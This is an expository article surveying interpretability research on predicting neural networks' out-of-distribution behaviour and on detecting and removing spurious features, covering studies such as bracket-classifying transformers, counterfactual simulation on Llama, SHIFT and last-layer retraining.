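Even a probe that reads a model's current state correctly may not reveal what the model will do in an untested setting. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of sparse autoencoders, Anthropic researchers wrote that they hoped interpretability could become a "test set for safety", which developers could use to check whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. Developers would then have to predict behaviour on new inputs from measurements on familiar ones. Researchers attempted such predictions in two 2025 studies, which seem to conflict on whether the measurements have to capture causes.

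### Counting or nesting

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training labels. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing as opening brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point in the string. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ of $n$ symbols, the conditions are

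$$\text{counting: } o(n) = c(n), \qquad \text{nesting: } o(n) = c(n) \ \text{ and } \ o(j) \ge c(j) \ \text{ for every } j.$$

| String | Data | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Familiar | True | True |
| `(()(` | Familiar | False | False |
| `())(` | Unfamiliar | True | False |

Every familiar string satisfies both rules or neither, so Li and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 strings like the one in the last row. A model that follows the counting rule labels all of these strings true, while one that follows the nesting rule labels them all false.

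The models had one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, and were trained with one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For each combination, the researchers trained 15 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but 66 labelled every unfamiliar string true, while 28 labelled at least 90% of them false. Varying only the starting weights or the data order sometimes changed the share of unfamiliar strings labelled false by more than 90 percentage points.

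Eighteen one-layer models followed neither rule. They labelled an unfamiliar string true if it began with an opening bracket. This shortcut gives the wrong label for about half of the false strings in the familiar data, so the models can't have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is a remnant of early training, because it appeared only in models trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused connections. So a mechanism with no visible effect on familiar data could determine a model's answers on unfamiliar data.

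### Predicting the rule from attention

An attention head gathers information from earlier positions in a text, giving each position a weight. These models produced their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights each head assigned from there. They looked for heads that track violations, the positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates their weights from those of all other brackets. They called a head hierarchical if it did this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

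In the familiar data, all such strings are false under both rules, and a model can recognise them by counting alone. A head that still tracks violations suggests that the model has learned something about nesting. The prediction is that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings will apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most unfamiliar strings false. But about a third of the models that labelled most unfamiliar strings false had no such head.

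Depth and weight decay also influence which rule a model learns, so the heads might only reflect these settings. To check, Li and colleagues predicted the behaviour of models they had not used to fit their predictors. The table gives the AUC for each predictor.

| Predictor | New models, known settings | New models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
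| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Developers who know how other models with the same settings behaved can best predict a new model's rule from that behaviour, without looking inside the model. The internals become useful when the settings are new. General statistics, such as the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, although they don't measure nesting. The advantage of the heads is that people can understand why they might indicate the nesting rule.

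### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Almost all models with hierarchical heads had violation-detecting heads, sign-matching heads, or both. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions. All the unfamiliar strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last bracket is not a violation and sign-matching heads give more weight to the positions without violations.

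Li and colleagues then made all heads in each model spread their attention equally over all earlier positions. This ablation weakened the nesting rule in models with violation-detecting heads, which is consistent with those heads helping to apply it. It strengthened the rule in models with sign-matching heads, so those heads had been suppressing it. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects, and so did replacing each head's attention with its average. Both types of head were nevertheless about equally good signs that a model nests, so a head can predict a behaviour that it suppresses.

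Ablation affects the two types of head differently only when researchers classify the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When Li and colleagues classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. A researcher with only familiar data could therefore have predicted the rule but not identified the heads that suppress it.

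Ablation tests on familiar data would have been misleading too. The ablation reduced accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar data had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. If so, an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the ablated component doesn't matter.

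It is unclear why a model would develop heads that suppress its own rule. They don't seem to be remnants of early training, because weight decay made them more common. Li and colleagues conjecture that the heads are a side effect of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

### Turning statements into questions

The second experiment used 79 language models with about 19 million parameters each, compared with at most 153,000 in the bracket models. The language models learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give the same question for all familiar sentences, but they differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The main-clause rule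 gives the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that gave more than 20% of their attention to the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such heads in 59 of 79 models. Their figures imply that 45 of these 59 models (76%) preferred the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 models without such a head. The difference is clear, but the 76% precision may make the prediction seem much more reliable than it is, because about two thirds of all the models preferred the main-clause rule anyway.

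Ablating the heads changed the models' use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. In this experiment, the heads predicted use of the rule but had no detectable influence on it.

### Simulating the price-tag task

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer a given prompt correctly. They used five tasks: finding the name that occurs only once in a sentence, judging whether a price is within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that should not affect how the task is solved, such as changing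 the currency symbol or adding spelling errors.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, requires an algorithm that describes how the model solves the task when it succeeds. For the price-tag task, earlier research had found an algorithm that separately checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, then answers "yes" if the price passes both checks. The following example uses invented prices.

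1. **Locate the checks.** Take pairs of familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. Search for a small part of the activations that carries the result of a check. Copying this part from one prompt's run into another's should change the answer exactly as the algorithm predicts. In Llama, the lower-limit check was in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-limit check in layers 11 and 12.
2. **Run the new prompt.** It asks whether an item that costs £7.50 is between £5 and £10, and the model answers "yes". If the model used the algorithm, the item must have passed both checks.
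3. **Test the lower-limit check.** Take a familiar prompt that fails only this check, such as an item for $6 and a range of $8 to $12. The model's answer is "no". Copy the result of the lower-limit check from the new prompt's run into this one. The answer should change to "yes".
4. **Test the upper-limit check.** Do the same with a prompt that fails only that check, such as an item for $9 and a range of $3 to $5.
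5. **Calculate a score.** Repeat the test with several familiar prompts and measure how often the model gives the expected answers. A high score predicts that its answer to the new prompt is right.

If copying a check doesn't have the expected effect, the model probably reached its original "yes" in some other way, so the answer is less trustworthy. The method needs no examples of wrong answers. When it takes the expected results from the model's own answer, as here, it doesn't need the right answer to the new prompt either. But it could then miss cases where a check gives the wrong result and the model's answer follows from it.

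Value probing uses the same activations but takes less compute. Huang and colleagues train a classifier on familiar prompts to read the value of a variable, such as whether the price passed a check. They then use the classifier's certainty on a new prompt to predict the model's behaviour. Activations that lie between the usual patterns for "passed" and "failed" suggest that something went wrong.

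They compared both methods with confidence scores, which use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, and with ordinary probes trained to separate right from wrong answers. The table gives the AUC for the price-tag task, where half of the test answers were right.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Different currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Ordinary probe, end of prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
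| Ordinary probe, located checks | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

An ordinary probe scored best on familiar prompts but lost most of its predictive power after the currency symbol changed. Counterfactual simulation lost much less and was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. In the task with repeated names, it reached an AUC of 0.997 after the researchers replaced American names with Chinese ones, compared with 0.767 for the best confidence score.

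Huang and colleagues explain this by noting that counterfactual simulation, unlike an ordinary probe, uses only activations that control the answer. But the choice of activations doesn't fully explain the difference, since an ordinary probe on the located checks scored only 0.693 with the new currency symbol. Testing what the activations do was more reliable than learning which ones correlate with right answers.

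### When simpler methods are enough

Confidence scores did as well as counterfactual simulation when the shift was mild. In the city task, each prompt starts with two example cities and their countries. When both cities were in Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, close to the 90% on familiar prompts, and both methods had an AUC of 0.93. When both were in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of confidence scores fell to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

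Simpler methods are also competitive when researchers know little about the mechanism. The multiple-choice questions cover subjects from algebra to international law, and the only mechanism Huang and colleagues could use was the one that selects an option. On familiar questions, confidence scores had an AUC of 0.810 and counterfactual simulation had 0.785. In the Harry Potter task, confidence in the answer's key words reached 0.931 when the passages were longer than usual, and an ordinary probe reached 0.830. Confidence scores are much less suited to long, free-form answers, because the probability of individual words is a poor indicator of whether the whole answer is right.

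### Do the two studies conflict?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The heads in the question experiment seem to be a counterexample, because they predicted a model's rule but had no detectable role in applying it. The sign-matching heads are a different kind of exception because they affect the answers, but in the opposite direction.

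Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies predict different things. Li and colleagues made one prediction per model. A by-product of learning to nest can identify the models that nest, even if it does nothing useful. Huang and colleagues made one prediction per prompt for a single model. A head that behaves the same way on every prompt can't distinguish the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong, so they needed something that changes when the computation fails.

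The two studies also test predictions under different kinds of shift. Li and colleagues measured attention only on familiar strings, so unfamiliar strings could not affect their measurements. Their predictions depended on the relationship between heads and rules remaining stable across models, and this relationship weakened when the training settings were new. The settings play the role of environments here. Huang and colleagues measured activations on the shifted prompts themselves, where any accidental association between activations and correct answers could no longer hold.

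The causal tests also differ. Ablation removes a pattern, but the rest of the network may compensate, so an ablation without effect can be inconclusive. Copying a value from one run to another tests whether that value controls the answer as it would in the proposed algorithm. If a series of copies changes the answer as expected, that is evidence for the algorithm.

A representation can have a strong causal effect on a model's answer and still be a poor predictor of whether that answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found that the more reliably copying a representation changed the answer as expected, the better that representation usually predicted correctness. But this relationship disappeared among representations that controlled the answer almost perfectly. Some in the early layers had strong effects but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not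 its final answer is right.

### Realism and instrumentalism

The two studies also reflect an old disagreement in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that a good theory describes things that exist, such as forces and particles. By this standard, an explanation of a network should identify the parts and steps that produce its answers. Instrumentalists hold that a theory only has to predict what we observe. For example, we often predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires without settling whether anything in the brain corresponds to a belief.

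Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist view. They treat hierarchical structure as part of the researcher's model of the network, and consider that model good enough if it allows correct predictions. Correct predictions may be all a developer needs to decide whether to release a network. The developer would want to know whether it will fail on certain inputs, and could find out why later.

The realist can reply that a correlation may stop holding without warning, and that knowing the mechanism helps us judge when it will. Biderman and colleagues also want explanations to predict which interventions would change a model's behaviour, not only when it will generalise or fail. The sign-matching heads fail the intervention test if we take them to be the mechanism of the nesting rule. A developer who strengthened them to make a model nest more reliably would probably make it nest less reliably.

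The bracket experiment also shows that a successful prediction is not enough to establish a mechanism, because a by-product of the mechanism can support the same prediction. Establishing the mechanism therefore also requires an intervention on the shifted data, although this is unnecessary if the goal is only a warning.

### Larger models and unknown mechanisms

Both studies depend on conditions that are rare in practice. Li and colleagues knew the two candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of models to see which heads were associated with which rule. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a leading language model, and a single head probably matters less in a large one. Huang and colleagues used a larger model but needed a known algorithm for each task, and they assumed that its variables occupy linear parts of the activations. Their method also runs the model many times for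 each prompt, so they did not apply it to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still lists detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

One way to avoid the need for a known mechanism is to look for general warning signs. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare such signs to cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease before they understood the biology. They study image classifiers and treat the activations for each class, taken just before the final layer, as a cloud of points. Their theory gives the number of dimensions needed to separate $P$ clouds after a random projection as

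$$N = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})},$$

where $D$ is the effective dimension of the clouds, $R$ their effective radius and $\Psi$ a measure between 0 and 1 called utility.

Chou and colleagues trained networks with nearly identical accuracy on familiar classes, then measured how well a new linear classifier could use their activations to recognise other classes. Networks with lower $D$ and lower $\Psi$ did worse. The result for $D$ may seem surprising, because halving $D$ halves $N$ and so makes the familiar classes easier to separate. The researchers think these networks had become too specialised in the familiar classes.

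The same signs worked on 20 publicly available network designs trained on ImageNet, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet, but where the older weights had higher dimension and utility, they transferred better to other data. This extends the instrumentalist approach to networks that people use, although the test measured how well the features support a new classifier, not whether the original classifier stays accurate when the data shift.

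Another approach compares a network's circuits between training environments. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extract a circuit for each class in each environment and calculate the similarity $S_{ij}$ between the circuit for class $i$ in one environment and the circuit for class $j$ in another. With $c$ classes, their score is

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij}.$$

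Suppose the circuits for cows in photographs and in sketches have a similarity of 0.8, and those for camels 0.7. If the similarities between cow and camel circuits are 0.3 and 0.2, the score is the difference between the two averages, $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. A high score means that the network uses similar circuits for the same class across domains and different circuits for different classes.

Banerjee and colleagues ranked 48 networks by this score on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the networks' accuracy in an environment they had not trained on, compared with 0.73 for a ranking by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. On DomainNet, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.62. The method needs no data from the new environment, but it needs several training environments. With one, the correlation fell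 to between 0.39 and 0.52.

These figures warrant caution. The 48 networks differ in design and training method, so the score may partly reflect those differences, which developers already know. In the bracket experiment, training settings alone predicted the rule better than attention did when the settings were familiar. Networks trained with IRM also had the highest accuracy on new environments in this study, and ordinarily trained ones the lowest, whereas IRM had no such advantage in DomainBed. The link between the score and accuracy is also an assumption. Banerjee and colleagues prove only that a network with perfect accuracy in all environments must have circuits that are stable in a certain sense, and they support the rest with the observed correlations. A low similarity could also come from the extraction method, since GPT-2 contains very different circuits that perform the same task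 equally well.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests such predictions on language models. Entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, and have to predict whether the model will still answer correctly after the change. For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that calculates the answer for other permitted numbers, so the organisers can generate as many variants as they need. The competition uses 180 problems and at least eight models.

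Early baselines suggest that the task is hard. On a sample of problems with an eight-billion-parameter model, a simple probe predicted 58% of cases correctly and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty during its reasoning predicted 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The results varied by 7.5 and 10.1 percentage points respectively, so the probe's advantage over guessing is uncertain. Entrants may use activations, output probabilities or both, so the winning method may not depend on understanding the model's mechanism. The organisers scheduled the final results for December 2026.

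## Can explanations be used to find and remove unstable features?

If a developer expects a model to fail on new data, an explanation might reveal which spurious feature the model uses. The developer could then stop the model from using that feature and check the result on data where the feature is misleading.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Heat maps have exposed some well-known shortcuts, such as a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also expose shortcuts when users don't know what to look for. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They called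 a model spurious if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

One study scored four kinds of heat map for visual similarity to an ideal map, where 1 means identical. On hand X-rays with a tag, the heat maps of models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marks only the tag. The heat maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so the methods also raised false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed when a model relied on a blurred background.

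A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. On these images, for three of the four methods, the maps from spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' scale. The maps differed, but a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag, and maps from two normal models might differ just as much.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept researchers defined in advance, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings for spurious models.

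| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but the only participants who rejected the model were those who had been warned and had concept scores. Concept scores can test only for concepts that somebody has already thought of.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations often contain the necessary information in a form people can't see. For each of three artificial shortcuts, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it on images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on the explanations of 140 models to identify which models had been trained with the shortcut, and tested it on the other 60. It was right 71% to 89% of the time, depending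 on the shortcut and the type of explanation. However, its training data included labelled examples of models with the same shortcut, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut doesn't have.

False alarms remain a problem. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes a test that adds a feature correlated with the model's output without changing the predictions. When the added feature was a bright pixel in the corner of an image, several common explanation methods wrongly treated it as important.

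Other recent results are more encouraging. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, traced predictions to specific regions of individual training images, which exposed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional heat maps missed. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports a test with five spurious correlations planted in sound recordings. The classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method, which looks for concepts that recur across many explanations, clearly identified three of the four and described the other, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms, but five planted correlations make a small test.

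For text, *UNMASK* (2026) proposes a check that uses the training data. Suppose that a director's name usually appears in positive film reviews. The check takes the negative reviews that mention the name and measures how often the model wrongly calls them positive. If the rate is 30%, compared with 10% for negative reviews without the name, the model may be relying on the name. The rate might also be higher because negative reviews that mention a famous director are milder than others, so *UNMASK* tests the flagged cues further with edited texts. The check needs counterexamples, so it cannot be used if every review with the name is positive.

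### Building invariance into the explanation

These methods explain a model that already exists. Researchers can instead train a model to select a small part of each input and base its prediction on that part alone. The selected part, called a rationale, then shows what information the prediction used. Standard methods select the most predictive words, which may be spurious. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, add a condition:

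$$\max_{m}\ I(Y; Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z = m \odot X, \quad Y \perp E \mid Z.$$

Here the mask $m$ selects a few words $Z$ from the text $X$, and $I$ is mutual information. The last condition applies IRM's condition to the selected words, requiring that the environment $E$ give no further information about the label $Y$ once $Z$ is known.

Chang and colleagues illustrate this with reviews that rate a beer's smell. Each review contains a passage about smell, which determines the rating, a passage about taste, and an overall verdict. In the first environment, half of the smell passages are positive, and each of the three parts agrees with the rating 90% of the time. The second environment differs only in that 60% of smell passages are positive. The probability of a positive rating stays at 0.9 given a positive smell passage, but rises to 0.912 given a positive taste passage and 0.926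 given a positive verdict, so only the smell passage meets the condition.

In practice, the method trains two predictors. Both see the rationale, but only one also sees which environment the text came from. If their losses are $L_i$ without this information and $L_e$ with it, the network that selects the words minimises, in the simplest version,

$$L_i + \lambda\,(L_i - L_e).$$

The gap is zero for an invariant rationale, because knowing the environment doesn't improve the prediction. In the beer example, if the environments are of equal size, the overall verdict has a loss of 0.324 on the pooled data, slightly lower than the smell passage's 0.325, but its gap is about 0.001. The network therefore selects the smell passage only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.

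Chang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews to which they had added a comma or a full stop. The punctuation matched the label in 90% and 70% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% and 30% of cases in the test data. A standard method selected the punctuation in 78% of test reviews and classified 72% of the reviews correctly. The invariant method never selected it and classified 87% correctly. In a less artificial test, each method selected 20 words to explain ratings of appearance in beer reviews. For the invariant method, 58% of the selected words matched human annotations, compared with 14% and 16% for two other methods.

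The method did not need punctuation to be labelled as spurious, but like IRM it needed environments in which the shortcut's strength differed. It also trains a new model, so it can't diagnose an existing one. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a standard rationale containing a spurious word may faithfully describe what a model does. Someone auditing a finished model would want the rationale to include that word.

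*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same idea to graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. It divides each graph into a part $C$ that determines the label and a remainder $S$, with

$$Y = f(C), \qquad Y \perp S \mid C.$$

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) outlines the procedure. A network proposes the division, and the method then alters the network's representation of the remainder, $S$, to create perturbed versions of the graph that serve as environments. If a group of atoms makes a molecule toxic, for example, the prediction should stay the same whatever the rest of the molecule looks like. But if the network has chosen the wrong part, and that part matches the label in every training graph, its predictions will still be right after every change to the remainder, so the perturbations won't reveal the mistake.

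### Retraining only the last layer

The simplest way to remove a known shortcut is to retrain the network's last layer, which doesn't require an explanation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks that rely on a spurious feature often learn the right features too. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, a network's accuracy on the worst group was 73.8%. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised it to 93.7%. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

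They therefore keep all but the last layer of the trained network and train a new last layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. The table compares worst-group accuracies on two image and two text datasets.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
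| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the four tasks, with far less computation. It needs group labels only for a small validation set, while group DRO also needs them for all the training data. It lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is usually a helpful clue. Both methods work only if the spurious feature is already known.

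Later work explains these gains and shows their limits. Some researchers had found that retraining helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of both datasets and found significant gains only when the second was better balanced than the first. They attribute much of the success of some methods that don't use group labels to hidden balancing of the groups. One such method gives more weight to examples that the first model gets wrong, which often come from the smaller groups. On medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining could help the worst group but that models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

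### Deleting features that a person judges irrelevant

If the training data contain no counterexamples, developers can't build a balanced dataset from them. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, designed a method called SHIFT for this case. It has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
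2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data without those features.

They tested it on short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The first step found 67 features, and they judged 55 of these irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

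The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* compares SHIFT with the simpler approach of deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training texts and training a new probe. The table combines results from both sources.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
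| Ablating only ten features of individual words | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Deleting gendered words | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

SHIFT recovered most of the accuracy that balanced labels would have given, without using any. SAE features also worked better than neurons. Even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to choose which 55 neurons to ablate, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

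But deleting a few kinds of word worked as well as SHIFT with retraining. Most of SHIFT's initial gain came from ten features in the layer where the model first represents individual words, so the task doesn't show that SAEs can isolate more abstract concepts. The comparison depends on the layer, though. The word-deletion result came from a probe on layer 1. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deleting words gave an overall accuracy of only 86.5%.

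Deleting words requires the developer to know that gender is the problem. SHIFT could in principle reveal a problem that nobody had noticed, because a person inspects every important feature. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers who judged the features had themselves arranged the data so that gender predicted profession. A fairer test would give the features to people who didn't know what was wrong, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heat maps.

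Later versions have mostly made SHIFT faster or more automatic. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes a version that selects features using labels for the spurious attribute, then replaces the human judge with a language model. Scores with and without this judge had a correlation of 0.81, so much of the method's performance may come from the labels. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaces human judgement with a search on the balanced data. Both versions require the spurious attribute to be known in advance, which removes SHIFT's main advantage over simpler methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a faster way to choose features. It is about as accurate as SHIFT and removes fewer features, but the evidence comes from the same biographies.

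### Suppressing a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after it has learned the shortcut. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, suppresses unwanted concepts while a language model is still learning the new task. Researchers first choose directions in the activations that stand for these concepts. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the method replaces the activations $h$ during training with

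$$h' = h - V V^\top h.$$

This sets the activations' components along the chosen directions to zero. Training can't reduce the error by relying on those components, so it has to use other information. The method needs no counterexamples, but somebody has to recognise which directions represent the unwanted concept.

The result also depends on how accurate the directions are. If a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activations and the chosen direction is 30 degrees off, the projection leaves a remainder of length 0.5. Training could amplify this remainder. Errors in an SAE's dictionary would therefore weaken the method. A network may also represent the same concept in several directions, and the researchers may not find them all.

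*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* counts this work among several follow-ups to SHIFT that found promising results on more complex data, though still in fairly artificial settings. The post proposes harder tests in which deleting words would not be enough. One is to improve a deception probe, and another is to edit a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, so that flattery no longer raises the score. Such tests would show whether the methods can separate what users want from what merely looks good to them.

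### When counterexamples are scarce

Explanations may be most useful when a few counterexamples exist but are too rare for ordinary balancing. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several repairs under these conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. The smallest groups each had only eight and two. The shortcuts included the tint of tissue samples from different hospitals and a watermark on photographs of faces.

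Methods based on explanations generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop, was the most consistent. It searches for a small change to an image that reverses the model's decision, then adds the changed images to the training data. For example, if tinting an image of healthy tissue changes the model's decision from "healthy" to "cancer", training on the tinted image with the label "healthy" can teach the model to ignore the tint. The method needs no group labels, but someone or something must judge whether a change has altered the true class.

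The other methods in the study do need group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them automatically with a tool that sorts heat maps into clusters, hoping that each cluster would correspond to a different way of reaching a decision. The tool worked poorly when the features were complex or the smallest groups were very small. Developers most need help with very small groups, because they are unlikely to notice a handful of unusual images themselves.

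Scarcity also makes it hard to check a repair. If a group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that this made the choice of settings unreliable. They could still measure how well most of the repairs worked because they had set aside much larger test sets with enough images from every group. A hospital with only 1,000 labelled images would not have such a test set.
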